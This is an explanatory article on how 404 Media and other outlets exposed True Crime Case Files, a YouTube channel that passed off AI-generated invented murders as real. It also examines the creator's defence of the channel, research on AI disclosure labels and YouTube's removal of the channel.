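# 404 Media's exposure of the AI-generated YouTube channel True Crime Case Files

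## What was True Crime Case Files, and how was it exposed?

True Crime Case Files was a YouTube channel that presented more than 150 invented murder stories as real cases. It started around the end of 2023, and its creator made the videos with generative AI. In August 2024, The Denver Post showed that the murder in the channel's most popular video had never happened. YouTube deleted the channel in January 2025, while a reporter from the technology news site 404 Media was still working on a story about it. In February, 404 Media published an interview with the creator, whom it called Paul because he had reported threats.

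Four journalists who had worked at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, founded 404 Media in August 2023 and own it. They have written often about AI slop, which is cheap AI-made content published in bulk to attract views. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a paper on how people understand the term, adds that such content is derivative and that the word is usually an insult. The paper opens with the example of a one-minute melodrama, viewed 186.5 million times, about a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) quotes 404 Media's phrase for this bulk posting, "brute force attacking the algorithms", which means posting enough that recommendation systems will pick some of it up.

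### The channel

Paul's description of his channel presented the cases as real. He promised cold cases, crime scenes, expert insights and a "portal into the thrilling world of real-life criminal investigations", according to Dexerto's *Is this true crime YouTube page with millions of views real?* (2024). He did not say anywhere on the page that the cases were invented.

A typical video lasted about 25 minutes and contained no footage. A synthetic voice, similar to a radio announcer's, read the story over still pictures of suburban houses, living rooms, police cars outside a crime scene, and each victim, witness and suspect. In Kaleidoscope's *can AI create 'ethical' true crime?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *kill switch*, Henry Larson, the reporter who wrote the 404 Media article, recalled that the faces were glossy and "kind of plasticky", all with perfect teeth. He said that in most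 of the plots, somebody with power exploits or murders somebody with less of it. The pairs included a sheriff and his secretary, a teacher and a student, and a parent and a stepchild. The videos grew more sexual and scandalous over the months.

In August 2024 Dexerto counted 104 long videos and more than 83,000 subscribers. At about the same time, the Denver television station 9News put the number of subscribers above 85,000 in *YouTube video about a murder in Colorado reached nearly 2 million views* (2024). By the time YouTube removed the channel, it had about 100,000 subscribers and over 150 videos. Gizmodo's *An AI-Generated ‘True Crime’ Series Has Millions of Views* reported that some videos had a few hundred views and others had tens or hundreds of thousands. The channel's fame therefore came from a small number of hits.

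Sources disagree about when the channel started. Larson put it around Thanksgiving 2023 in *The biggest plot twist in a viral 'true crime' story?*, his version of the story for the American radio network NPR. In the *kill switch* episode, the host, Dexter Thomas, gave January 2024. 9News wrote that the channel had been growing since December 2023, and in August 2024 both Dexerto and The Denver Post described it as eight months old, which fits December or the turn of the year. Paul may have had the idea at Thanksgiving and uploaded the first video some weeks later, but nobody has published the date of that upload.

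### The Littleton murder

On 30 July 2024 Paul posted "Husband's Secret Gay Love Affair with Step Son Ends in Grisly Murder". In the video, Richard Engelbert, a successful real estate agent in Littleton, near Denver, is married to Wendy, a school principal. For two years he has had a secret sexual relationship with her son Harrison, a 21-year-old student and part-time bartender. Richard also meets other men in the houses he is selling. In 2014 Harrison kills him. Harrison admits the relationship to the police, a jury convicts him of second-degree murder, and the judge sentences him to 25 years without parole. The narrator says that local and national media followed the case.

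That last detail caused the trouble. Within weeks nearly two million people had watched the video, and some of them wrote to The Denver Post. A few only pointed out a strange video, but others were angry, and at least one asked why the paper had never covered the murder. An editor passed the emails to Elizabeth Hernandez, who had been at the paper in 2014 and thought she would have remembered such a salacious case. She told Larson that she felt "rage" when she read the complaint.

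Hernandez published her findings in The Denver Post's *A “true crime” video about a Littleton man’s “secret gay love affair”* (2024). The narrator had claimed that the case received publicity, but her Google searches found no coverage from 2014. Sergeant Krista Schmit of the Littleton police said that the department had investigated no such crime and had never dealt with anyone with the names used in the video. Eric Ross, spokesman for the district attorney of the 18th Judicial District, searched Colorado's court records for the names and found none. The state's Department of Corrections listed no inmate named Harrison Engelbert. The prison check is particularly good evidence, because a man who had started a 25-year sentence without parole in 2014 or later should still have been in prison.

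Searches for the minor characters, including District Attorney Laura Mitchell, Detective James Cattle and a neighbour named Luby Johnson-Guntz, also found nothing, though Mitchell and Cattle would have held public posts. Reverse image searches, which look for other copies of a picture on the web, did not match the portraits to any real people.

The video also contradicted itself and got facts about Colorado wrong. The narrator first puts the murder on Bleak Street, which does not exist in Littleton, and later on Oak Street. The pronunciation of "Engelbert" keeps changing. Wendy Engelbert has to abandon her campaign for school superintendent, which is not an elected office in Colorado. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, watched the video for the paper and immediately noticed the odd voice and studio-style portraits that looked almost but not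 quite human.

The police, court and prison records, together with the missing news coverage, establish that the murder did not happen, but they don't show how the video was made. The paper's only evidence for that was the voice, the faces and the slips, and Hernandez wrote cautiously that the story was fiction "by all appearances" and that the video was "likely" the product of generative AI. *Incident 804*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is less precise and attributes the video to "deepfake technology". A deepfake normally imitates a real person, and nobody has found a real person whom this video imitates.

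Reporters also checked two of the channel's other hundred videos. 9News asked Gordon McLaughlin, the district attorney in Fort Collins, Colorado, about a video with 200,000 views in which a jealous husband there had supposedly killed his wife in 2019. McLaughlin said the case was not real, was not based on a real one and did not even resemble one. Colorado Hometown Weekly's *Viral video about Littleton murder is fake, law enforcement says* (2024) noted that both Colorado videos got basic facts about their towns wrong. Dexerto looked into a third video, about a 19-year-old in Sedona, Arizona, murdered after marrying a 65-year-old woman, and found no court documents or news reports of what the description called a "sensational trial". Dexerto's writer thought the whole catalogue was invented, but acknowledged that nobody had officially confirmed it.

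### Who believed it

The Littleton video had drawn 8,000 comments by the time Hernandez wrote about it, roughly one for every 250 views. Dexerto quoted one viewer who wrote, "This wasn't an affair, it was abuse." Another was appalled at the mother for thinking about her career. A third, in a comment that Futurism repeated from the 404 Media article, was confident that the relationship had started well before the stepson was 19.

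People talk about soap opera characters in much the same way, so these remarks do not settle the matter by themselves. The comments Larson described on *kill switch* are harder to explain that way. Viewers faulted the police for missing things and proposed theories that investigators had overlooked. A few people objected that they could find no trace of the case online, but other commenters drowned them out.

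Paul told Larson that he deleted as many comments calling the videos fake as he could. The comment section therefore overstates how many viewers believed the videos, and it may have persuaded some who would otherwise have doubted them. The emails to The Denver Post are better evidence, because Paul had no control over them and because writing to a newspaper takes more conviction than commenting on a video. They show that some people believed the murder was real. No one has surveyed the two million viewers, so the share who believed it is unknown.

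### From the debunking to the interview

The Denver Post's story spread. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it on 31 August 2024 as *A 'true crime' video about a man's 'secret affair'*, dropping the word "gay" from the headline. Paul still added around fifty videos and gained well over ten thousand subscribers between Dexerto's count in August and the channel's deletion in January. Anyone who searched for the Littleton case could now learn that it was fake, but people watching the channel's next video had no particular reason to search.

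Larson, who usually reports on criminal justice, wanted to know what kind of person would make such a channel, so he wrote to a contact email he found for it. The Denver Post and Dexerto had both reported in August that the page gave no contact details. Paul may have added an address afterwards, or the earlier reporters may have missed it. Larson suspected that Paul, who thought of himself as a filmmaker, wanted some attention. Even so, Paul was reluctant to go on the record and didn't agree to talk by phone until December 2024.

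Larson then asked YouTube for comment. He said on NPR that the company replied a few days later that it had deleted the channel, and on *kill switch* that three or four of Paul's other channels were deleted too. Futurism dates the removal to January 2025. YouTube cited child safety, but not the use of AI or the false claim that the stories were true. Tubefilter's *YouTube shuts down “true crime” channel that was all AI lies* (2025) named the Littleton video as the reason for the deletion, but the company statement it quotes refers to "multiple violations" and names no video. The timing suggests that Larson's question prompted the removal, since YouTube had left the Littleton video up for about five months after it was publicly exposed as fake.

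404 Media published Larson's article, *A ‘True Crime’ Documentary Series Has Millions of Views*, on 13 February 2025. It opens with Hernandez and her tips, crediting her with the discovery. The article added an account from Paul, the man behind the channel. Reporters in 2024 had inferred from records and odd-looking faces that the cases were invented and the videos AI-made. Paul admitted both for the whole channel and explained that he had deliberately left out any mention of AI because his earlier, labelled videos had found almost no viewers. He also argued that invented victims are better than real ones. The article included YouTube's response, which, oddly, gave a reason other than the fake murders for removing the channel.

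Larson told the story twice more. The NPR version came out on 14 April 2025 and included the sister of a real murder victim. The *kill switch* episode followed on 21 May and included two true-crime podcasters who were impatient with Paul's explanations.

### Slop or true crime?

The article caused a small dispute inside 404 Media, which the editors discussed in *DOGE's Website, Hacked*, the 19 February episode of their podcast. Joseph Cox, who edited the piece first, read it as a story about true crime, as Larson did. Jason Koebler, who edited it second, read it as a story about "classic AI slop", which he had been covering for months, but in a new niche of grisly murders and unusually long videos. He admitted to "a little bit of beef" with the writer over it.

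Paul turned out to be more of a true-crime obsessive than the hustler Koebler had expected, and he knew the genre well enough to imitate it at length. Much of the slop Koebler had written about came from people trying to get a huge number of views from a one-line chatbot prompt, and his first question was where to find the PDF that taught them how. Koebler acknowledged Paul's knowledge of the genre but still classed the videos as slop. He did not believe that Paul had set out to comment on the genre, and he doubted that Paul's intent mattered, since the result was the same either way.

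Cox wasn't convinced by Paul as a social critic either. But he thought journalists could learn what Paul had realized too late, that much of the true-crime audience comes for entertainment, and partly to be frightened, and not really for the truth. Advertisers sell security cameras to this audience.

Koebler is right that the videos were slop by the usual definition: they were cheap, AI-made and numerous, and Paul wanted views. But the case became news because viewers believed the murders were real, which the definition leaves out. Nobody who watched the ginger cat video thought a cat had really lost his partner, whereas people who watched the Engelbert video wrote to a newspaper to complain about its coverage. Calling the videos slop explains how one man could make so many, but people complained because the videos were presented as "true crime", and on that point Cox and Larson had the better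 argument.

Emanuel Maiberg, another of the founders, worried that these videos, unlike the obvious garbage in 404 Media's earlier slop stories, seemed closer to being good enough for people to enjoy, whether or not they knew about the AI. He could imagine the same happening wherever an audience likes a fixed formula. Koebler gave the example of the hour-long YouTube lectures on the ancient cultures of the Americas that he had been falling asleep to for two months. He was fairly sure that the lecturer knew his subject, but he admitted that complete nonsense would have sent him to sleep just as well.

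## How were the videos made, and how did they earn money?

Paul learned his formula from *Dateline*, NBC's programme about real crimes. He had finished university just before the pandemic and was living with his parents, and the family watched hours of the show together. Larson told Kaleidoscope that Paul didn't much like it but taught himself how it worked. Sweaty Spice's *AI Slop*, a blog post that quotes the 404 Media article at length, lists the formula's parts as a scandalous affair, a brutal crime, the questioning of suspects and a "stunning trial". The Littleton video has all of them, in that order.

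Around the same time, Paul came across a live stream of AI-generated *Seinfeld* episodes and loved it. According to Larson, Paul was struck that it was weird and new and "probably cost nothing to make".

### Making a video

Each video began with a script. Paul wrote half of it and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, generated the other half, according to Futurism. Nobody has explained how he split the work. He may have supplied the plot and let the chatbot fill it in, since he had invented the outlines of his earlier AI films himself. At an ordinary narration pace of 150 words a minute, a 25-minute script runs to about 3,750 words, so Paul's half would have been nearly 1,900.

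Paul then made the pictures with an image generator that he declined to name, and used a speech program to read the script aloud. According to Dexerto, the videos mimicked established crime channels such as JCS and Explore With Us. Those channels build their episodes around recordings of real suspects and police officers, which Paul didn't have because his crimes were fictional.

This process probably explains some of the errors Hernandez noticed. A chatbot can change a street name partway through a long story, particularly if a second writer is adding passages, and a speech program can pronounce an unusual surname differently each time. A careful check of the finished video would have caught both.

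The titles usually gave away the whole plot, as in "Sheriff Murdered After Affair With His Secretary Got Exposed" and "Coach Gives Cheerleader HIV after Secret Affair, Leading to Pregnancy". Paul often added "(True Crime Documentary)" at the end. The thumbnails had similar text in big blocky letters.

Each video took about two and a half hours to make, according to Dexerto's *‘True crime’ YouTube channel removed over AI-generated stories*. That is very quick for a 25-minute documentary. At that speed, 150 videos would take 375 hours, or between nine and ten working weeks.

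Accounts of how often Paul posted differ. The same Dexerto article reports up to two videos a week, while Larson said on NPR that it was sometimes two or three. Dexter Thomas said in the Kaleidoscope episode that Paul eventually sped up to one "every day or so". Larson's figure fits the video counts. To reach 104 videos by late August 2024, Paul had to post about three a week if he started in January, and slightly fewer if he started at Thanksgiving. He then added about fifty more before the deletion, at a little over two a week. Daily posting from January would have produced more than 200 videos by August, so the pace Thomas described could only have been a short burst, unless Paul also took many videos down.

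Paul said that he worked on the channel full-time, but making three videos a week at two and a half hours each would take less than eight hours. That figure may not include thinking up plots, making thumbnails and moderating comments, and he also had three or four other channels. Or by "full-time" he may have meant only that he had no other job.

### Leaving out the label

Before the murder videos, Paul made parodies of the romantic films shown on the Hallmark Channel, an American cable network. They ran for four or five minutes and had titles like "Romance and Reindeer" and "Princess meets Fisherman". He put them on a channel called AI Film Studio and labelled each one as AI-made. Few people watched them. Paul told Larson that the best one "maybe got 20 views". Larson said in the Kaleidoscope episode that none passed 100, while Futurism reported that they got little more than 100 each.

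Paul told 404 Media that labelling videos as AI had put viewers off, partly because people were hostile to AI, and that the word alone left them "freaked out". Gizmodo repeated his remarks. He left the label out when he started True Crime Case Files, and the channel attracted views.

Paul dropped the disclaimer when he started a new channel in a different genre, with videos five times as long and much more lurid titles. He also had better software, and he admitted to 404 Media that the earlier tools were limited. Larson, who watched some of the romantic comedies, didn't think they were any good. Gizmodo's version, in which Paul took down the disclaimer and the views of his channel "began to take off", makes this sound like a before-and-after test, but he didn't remove the label from videos that were already up.

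The change of genre alone could explain much of the channel's success. *Who said crime was anti-social?* (Fry, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Tubular Labs showing that true-crime viewing on YouTube has grown roughly tenfold since early 2023. Fewer than 100 true-crime channels were operating at scale then, and there are now 3,000. Paul moved into one of the fastest-growing subjects on the site near the start of the boom, and there is no sign of similar growth in five-minute Hallmark parodies.

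Hiding the AI did not guarantee an audience either. Some of the unlabelled murder videos got only a few hundred views, and the one about the cheerleader got 10,000. Some channels that admit to using AI have found viewers. In *True Crime Documentaries Have Been So Successful That Less Scrupulous AI Creators*, Tones describes many AI crime channels that post three or four videos a week and draw thousands of views. One of them, CEN Stories, discloses its use of AI, but only in the written description, among summaries and hashtags. Tones adds that similar accounts on TikTok usually say their material is artificial. Few people read a notice like the one on CEN Stories, so it is a weak test of Paul's theory, but the TikTok accounts do count against the idea that a label drives viewers away.

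### Experiments on AI labels

Researchers have since tested the effect of disclosing AI use more carefully than Paul could. In the largest study, Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully of the University of Southern California examined TikTok engagement after the company introduced its AI disclosure policy. They also ran eight preregistered experiments, with methods and predictions fixed in advance. They found that disclosure reduced engagement. *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, a summary of the work in the newsletter Science Says, reports a 7 to 8% drop in likes, based on 1,135,817 posts by 8,650 accounts.

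Carney and colleagues explain the penalty differently from Paul. They found that the label weakened the one-sided bond people form with a creator they follow, partly because viewers assumed the creator had made less effort. They ruled out general aversion to AI and worries about quality. The penalty disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded like hard work, such as Photoshop's neural filters. True Crime Case Files had a synthetic narrator and an anonymous owner, so its viewers may not have had much of a bond to lose.

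Other results point in the same direction. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School showed people identical content with and without a label, and engagement dropped substantially when the label said that AI had generated all of it. The drop was largest for emotional content, which would include stories of murder and betrayal. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment on more than 1.8 million consumers. Telling them that an influencer was AI reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of a video. This result comes closest to Paul's own worry that people would see the word "AI" and scroll past.

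However, *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, an overview by the public relations agency Sherlock Communications, cites a 2025 experiment with 911 participants in which labels made no significant difference to people's willingness to like, comment or share. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the same experiment, which compared ten label designs. Every design convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, so they had noticed the labels.

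Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied a large video platform in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* and, unlike most of the other studies, counted plays. They compared categories with a lot of AI content to categories with little, before and after the platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes of AI videos fell, but labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones. The researchers suggest that openness eased viewers' distrust. Their findings are preliminary, and labelled videos may have done better because the creators who label their work make better videos.

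Together, the studies suggest that a label hurts a video's performance, but probably not by much. The 7 or 8% drop is in likes rather than views, but it is far smaller than the gap between 100 views and two million. Paul was wrong to blame the failure of his romantic comedies mainly on the label.

Paul may still have been right that an AI label would hurt the murder videos, though for a reason he did not give. Viewers know a Hallmark romance is fiction, so an AI label on one reveals only how it was made. On a "true crime" video, the same label would have revealed that there was no crime. None of these experiments measured that loss, which could be far larger than the ordinary penalty for using AI. Joseph Cox of 404 Media thought Paul was probably right that people wouldn't have watched.

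A label might not have undone the videos' effect on people who did watch. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people saw a fake video of someone admitting guilt. Even participants who had read a warning, believed it and knew the video was fake were more inclined to think the person guilty. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments, which also found that a specific warning only partly reduced the effect. Richard and Harrison Engelbert don't exist, so a false impression of them can't harm them, but an impression of Littleton or of stepfathers might well persist despite a disclaimer.

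### Deleting the doubters

With no label on the videos, viewers who wondered about a story had to rely on the comments. Some commenters had looked stories up, but Paul was deleting their comments, along with negative ones in general.

On the Kaleidoscope podcast, Thomas compared the result to walking into a room where everybody is admiring something. A newcomer who isn't impressed starts to think the fault is his own. The hundreds of people discussing the police investigation seemed to have no doubts, but Paul had removed many of the viewers who did. Those who remained were sincere, which made them more persuasive than fake comments would have been.

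### What the channel earned

Paul earned his YouTube income through the YouTube Partner Program, which shares revenue with the channels it admits. Most of that money comes from ads shown with the videos, so videos with more views generally earn more.

Only Paul and YouTube know how much the channel earned. Larson asked him several times but never got a figure. Paul did say he was making enough to live on, and Larson understood the videos to be his only source of income. According to Futurism, Paul also spoke of a "gold rush" in which he had to "stake my claim" before anybody else had the idea.

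The only figure for earnings comes from Casey Fiesler, the technology ethicist who examined the Littleton video for The Denver Post. She thought it could easily have earned its creator tens of thousands of dollars, though she had not seen Paul's accounts. "The motivation for it is money," she said. Tubefilter confirms that the video was earning money.

Fiesler's estimate works out to $5 per thousand views if two million views earned $10,000. "Tens of thousands" strictly means at least $20,000, or $10 per thousand views. The newspaper did not report how she arrived at her estimate, so the lower figure is safer to use.

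Most of the channel's videos earned far less, even at the same rate. The video about the sheriff and his secretary had 30,000 views, which comes to $150 at $5 per thousand. The cheerleader video would have made $50, or $20 for each of the two and a half hours Paul spent on it. A video with a few hundred views would have made a dollar or two.

To earn $30,000 in a year at that rate, he would have needed six million views, and the Littleton video could have supplied a third of them. His claim to have lived off the channel is believable, but his income probably depended on a few hits. An unsuccessful video took him only an afternoon to make, so he could make many while he waited for the next hit.

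### Copycats, tutorials and podcasts

When Hernandez searched for the Littleton case in August 2024, she found dozens of knock-off YouTube videos, TikToks and web pages that summarized Paul's story. Anyone who checked the murder on Google at that point would have found several apparent sources, all derived from one invented script.

Other channels followed. On NPR, Larson named Hidden Family Crime Stories, True Crime Cases and Crime Tapes, and said they were putting out more AI-made crime videos every day. Jason Koebler of 404 Media found that some imitators reposted Paul's viral stories with new pictures, sometimes under the same title. He called it "layers of different grift". Some of the copies were also earning money.

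Paul could not easily complain about a rival copying him. Any channel may retell the facts of a real murder, so he would have had to say publicly that his stories were invented.

Tones also mentions Detective Challenge, a similar channel where the cases are false, and TrueCrimeAIMedia, which mixes real facts with invented ones. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified 24 YouTube channels that post only or mainly AI-generated courtroom, legal or police bodycam videos. Together they had more than 1.7 billion views, far more than Paul's channel.

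Koebler had wanted to know where to find instructions for making such videos. Paul seems to have worked without any, but by May 2025 other people were offering them. The Kaleidoscope episode plays a clip from a tutorial in which a cheerful presenter promises to show viewers how to make their own true-crime story video "and go viral".

By then Paul had moved to podcasts. He had lost his YouTube channels in January, but the stories worked nearly as well without the pictures, and a podcast feed let him publish them on many services at once. Thomas found them on Spotify and Amazon Music. The episodes carried advertisements, which Larson remembered as being for "hummus and universities and all sorts of weird stuff". Paul was still making new episodes and, as far as Larson could tell, still making money from them.

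## Why did the creator do it, and does his defence hold?

Paul told Larson he had no misgivings about the videos. He argued that invented murders hurt nobody, that the videos were a kind of art, and that "true crime" had never meant that a story had to be true. The first argument is the best, but it only works for videos that viewers know are fiction.

### Sparing real victims

Paul complains that true crime turns real deaths into entertainment, however much its makers talk about justice or caring for victims. He told Larson that his own stories gave people "all the luridness they want" without hurting anyone, which made them "sort of like the vegan alternative to true crime". He made a more modest claim in a remark repeated in Latin Times' *Popular 'True Crime' Series Was Actually Created Using AI*, saying there was "really no difference" between him and other creators except that he didn't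 use real people's suffering as his "vehicle".

Survivors, researchers and journalists have also long questioned who tells true crime stories and who profits from them, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. It adds that internet sleuths have made mistakes in ongoing cases and left "wreckage" behind.

Charlie Shunick's sister Mickey disappeared on 19 May 2012, when a stranger abducted and murdered her. Shunick, now an advocate for missing people, estimates that others have made thousands of videos, documentaries and podcasts about the case. She knows that true crime can hurt survivors again, but she told Larson that Paul is no better as long as he pretends his stories are real. Families in cold cases struggle to get the police or the press even to answer an email, and it "enrages" her that people were contacting a newspaper about a murder that never happened.

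The fake cases probably took up a few hours each for reporters, the police and two district attorneys' offices, and nobody has identified a real case that suffered. Shunick mainly objects to the pretence that the cases were real, though. Labelling them as fiction would have met most of that objection, because people who know that a murder is fictional don't ask a newspaper why it missed the story.

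Bob Motta and Lauren Bright Pacheco, who make a true-crime podcast together, replied to Paul on Kaleidoscope. Pacheco said he was assuming that all true-crime creators intend to exploit victims, and that she and Motta intended the opposite. She asked what Paul was doing with his profits, and Motta wondered whether any went to victims' organizations. Neither is a neutral judge, since Paul could have asked them the same question about their own profits. Motta, a former defence lawyer, made a podcast about his father's defence of the serial killer John Wayne Gacy, and a podcast Pacheco produced about another serial killer became a television series.

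But Motta also conceded part of the argument. He said many creators peddle the violence with no thought for families who will live with the crime for generations. He has friends who watch a programme on a crime channel and immediately write an episode about it. Against creators like that, he thought, Paul "might have a point". The concession is substantial because such a retelling adds nothing to what is known and can still renew a family's grief, while an invented story has no family to hurt.

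Pacheco also worried that fake cases presented as real would use up people's concern and leave less for actual victims. She compared the effect to Botox, which she said can dull empathy because people stop mirroring each other's faces. This is only an analogy, and she cited no research on true-crime audiences. People also cry over novels, and it isn't obvious that this makes them care less about real people.

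A simpler problem with the vegan comparison is that people who buy a vegan burger know what it is and choose it instead of meat, whereas many of Paul's viewers thought they were watching real true crime. Nobody has shown that his videos led them to watch less of the real kind.

Invented characters can also hurt real people indirectly. Tubefilter describes a video in which transgender teachers sleep with their students and kill to cover it up. Paul did not use a real person's tragedy, but anyone who believed the story came away with a false example of what transgender teachers do.

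### Absurdist art

Paul also called the videos an "absurdist art form". He told 404 Media that he was trying to "overdose the viewer on luridness", Futurism reported, so that people would have to face how invested they were in it. He also said, in a remark Latin Times repeated, that true crime had become a "national pastime, like bullfighting", and that people watched without asking why they enjoyed the violence. He gave characters outlandish names and added strange details as clues. He told Larson that the plots were so ludicrous that viewers should have assumed they were fake, and that it was their fault if they didn't.

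Some of the names do look like jokes. Examples may include Luby Johnson-Guntz, the neighbour in the Littleton video, and Gertrude Hartford-Beasley, the 65-year-old bride whom the Sedona video's title calls a "Bridezilla".

However, an unbelievable plot is a poor sign of satire in true crime. *Watching the Detectives* (Kort-Butler and Sittner Hartshorn, 2011) quotes the Biography Channel's description of a series in which New York detectives relive their "most unbelievable, entertaining, and often shocking cases". Viewers who have watched such programmes for years have learned that unbelievable things happen, so they have no reason to treat another such story as satire.

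Paul deleted comments from viewers who saw through the stories. If he had wanted his audience to get the joke, he could have left those comments up or revealed the hoax himself once a video had had its run. A hoax meant to make people question their own tastes has to let them find out they were fooled. The Denver Post exposed the Littleton video, but only to people who happened to read its story.

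The audience's reactions don't fit Paul's picture of passive spectators very well either. Dexerto quoted one viewer who thought it "unconscionable" that the mother had allowed the abuse, and frightening that she was also a school principal. Such indignation may be part of the fun of true crime, but it still shows some concern for the victim.

Motta said Paul's artistic message "sounds like complete BS", and Pacheco called it a disingenuous scam. On the 404 Media podcast, Jason Koebler said Paul had tried to "retcon" the videos, or reinterpret them after the fact, as a commentary on true crime. Joseph Cox also doubted Paul but still thought the case revealed an audience that watches mainly for entertainment. He said he might be making too much of this, because perhaps all true crime viewers already know it.

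The case gives Cox some support, because the videos satisfied a large audience without a single document or interview. But truth was part of the appeal for at least the people who complained to The Denver Post, who cared whether the murder was real and thought a real murder deserved proper reporting.

### "True crime is a genre"

Paul responded to the charge of lying by saying that "true crime" is the name of a genre and "not just two words melded together". He also called the genre "entertainment masquerading as news", a phrase that Gizmodo repeated.

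He is right that the genre is loose with facts. Kort-Butler and Sittner Hartshorn describe how documentary crime programmes add re-enactments, music, cliffhangers before commercials, and sometimes rumour and speculation. But these programmes start from real events. A viewer may expect embellished dialogue or suspense and still assume that somebody died.

Paul's claims also went well beyond the label "true crime". His channel's description promised real investigations and said that the videos would "uncover the truth". He set the murder in Littleton, a real city of about 45,000 people. In a clip that Kaleidoscope played, the narrator says that the Littleton Police Department "made a decisive move" just before noon on 4 July 2014. Paul could have kept the formula and invented the town, as crime fiction writers often do.

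His argument that "true" merely names a genre also undermines his claim to be making art. He told 404 Media that he wanted viewers to ask themselves why they cared so much that the story was true, but they could only do that if they had taken "true" literally. His business depended on the literal reading too, since he believed, according to the article as Sweaty Spice quotes it, that people wouldn't watch videos they knew to be fake.

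### Fear of crime

Larson told Paul he was wrong, and repeated it on Kaleidoscope. He objected to spreading false information, and he also thought true crime harms more people than the victims' families. When the local news opens with a nearby murder, people think crime is going up, and a podcast about a serial killer makes them a little more nervous around their neighbours. An invented murder might do the same, so sparing real victims wouldn't solve this problem.

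On NPR, Larson supported the point with a 2003 study in the *Journal of Communication*. He didn't name the authors, but his description fits *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime*, by Romer, Jamieson and Aday. The paper examined why Americans still saw violent crime as a widespread national problem while it was declining. One explanation was cultivation theory, associated with the communication researcher George Gerbner, which holds that heavy television viewing leads people to see the world as more dangerous. The theory had mostly concerned violent drama, and the study tested whether local news had a similar effect.

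The researchers used a national survey of perceived risk, the General Social Survey from 1990 to 1994 and a survey of more than 2,300 people in Philadelphia. People who watched local television news were more afraid of crime and more concerned about it, whatever the local crime rate, so living in a dangerous place doesn't explain the link. But surveys like these can't show that the news caused the fear, since anxious people may choose to watch more of it. The study was also about television news, and nobody has measured the effect of Paul's videos.

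Pew Research Center (2024) found a similar association among Americans who often follow local crime news. It also found that 32% of Americans saw local news about violent crime at least weekly, and 37% saw news about property crime that often. Yet the violent crime rate in 2022 was only about a fifth of the property crime rate.

Research on documentary crime programmes is more relevant here. Kort-Butler and Sittner Hartshorn analysed a telephone survey of 784 adults in Nebraska and compared local news, national news, crime dramas and nonfiction crime shows. After they allowed for age, sex, past victimization and other differences, only watching nonfiction shows was associated with greater fear. The link was modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, a daily viewer would score about a third of a point higher than someone who never watched. Watching these shows was not associated with a belief that crime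 was rising, nationally or locally. The survey therefore linked them only to greater worry, which is half of what Larson described.

Crime dramas had no significant link to fear in the Nebraska survey. The researchers suggest that nonfiction may have a greater psychological impact. If so, Paul made his stories more frightening by passing them off as real, and a label might have spared viewers some fear. But the evidence is weak, because an earlier study by Eschholz, Chiricos and Gertz did link dramas to fear.

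Newer work is mostly consistent with Larson's argument. Tremblay (2023), in *Assessing the Relationship Between True Crime Documentary and Podcast Consumption*, surveyed 665 American adults and linked true-crime documentaries and podcasts to fear of crime and protective behaviour. *News Media Use and Crime Perceptions* (2025) calls the results on news somewhat ambiguous and cites one study that found no link between news consumption and perceptions of crime.

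An experiment avoids the problem that fearful people may seek out crime stories. For *True Crime Exposure and Its Effects on Fear, Punitiveness, and Legal Compliance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 75 college students to hear a short true-crime podcast clip and 76 to a control group, then interviewed them. In the preliminary results, the clip raised women's fear and their sense of being at risk. An experiment with one clip can't show whether the fear lasts. According to The Debrief, a science news site, researchers who published a study in the *British Journal of Psychology* call the long-term effect "an open question", because true crime may also make people feel better prepared to avoid becoming victims.

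Paul's videos had several features that could frighten viewers, including violence, apparent realism and ordinary suburban settings. They ended with a conviction, which might have reassured viewers, but Eschholz and colleagues found that such endings did not seem to cancel out the fear. The videos plausibly made some people more afraid. If so, Paul's defence fails on this point, because he avoided one of the genre's harms but reproduced another.

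### What Paul wanted

Paul described himself to Larson as a filmmaker without a studio or high production costs. He thought his AI romantic comedies were very good. Larson believed Paul was drawn partly by the technology itself and the chance to be early with a new kind of entertainment. Paul's talk of a "gold rush" fits that account, but it fits an interest in money just as well, and he made his living from the channel.

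Nothing in the channel's description hinted at satire, which supports Koebler's view that the commentary came later. But Paul had labelled his earlier Hallmark films as parodies when they earned him almost nothing and no reporter was asking him to explain himself. So his interest in mocking formulaic television was probably real, even if he exaggerated its importance when he talked to Larson.

He may have wanted to make both satire and money, but he put money first when the two conflicted. A label or a few sceptical comments would have helped viewers understand the satire, but he expected a label to reduce his views, and he removed the comments. He also kept the odd names and made the plots more lurid over time, but those choices suited both aims, so they are weak evidence of his motives.

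## What did YouTube's rules say, and how have they changed?

YouTube deleted True Crime Case Files under its Community Guidelines, which govern what anyone may post, whether or not it earns money. According to Tubefilter, YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon said the channel had broken several of these guidelines, but he named only child-safety policies that "prohibit the sexualization of minors".

Paul disputes the charge and told Larson that all his characters were over 18. That fits the Littleton video, in which the stepson was about 19 when the relationship began. But Tubefilter reported that other videos involved children, and that at least one storyline concerned the sexual exploitation of a child. YouTube has not listed the videos it objected to, and they are no longer on the site to check. Paul's answer is also narrower than his usual defence, because he disputed the characters' ages without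 arguing that fictional people can't be exploited.

YouTube removed three or four of his other channels at the same time, and Larson reported no separate reason. YouTube may have found the same violations there. Its rules, as listed in its log of policy changes, also bar anyone whose channel it has terminated from using another channel to get around the ban.

Deletion is the harshest of YouTube's measures because it is the only one that makes a video unavailable to viewers. A video labeled as containing AI-made material stays up and can still earn money. If YouTube removes monetization, the creator loses income from the platform, but anyone can still watch the video.

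### The disclosure rule in 2024

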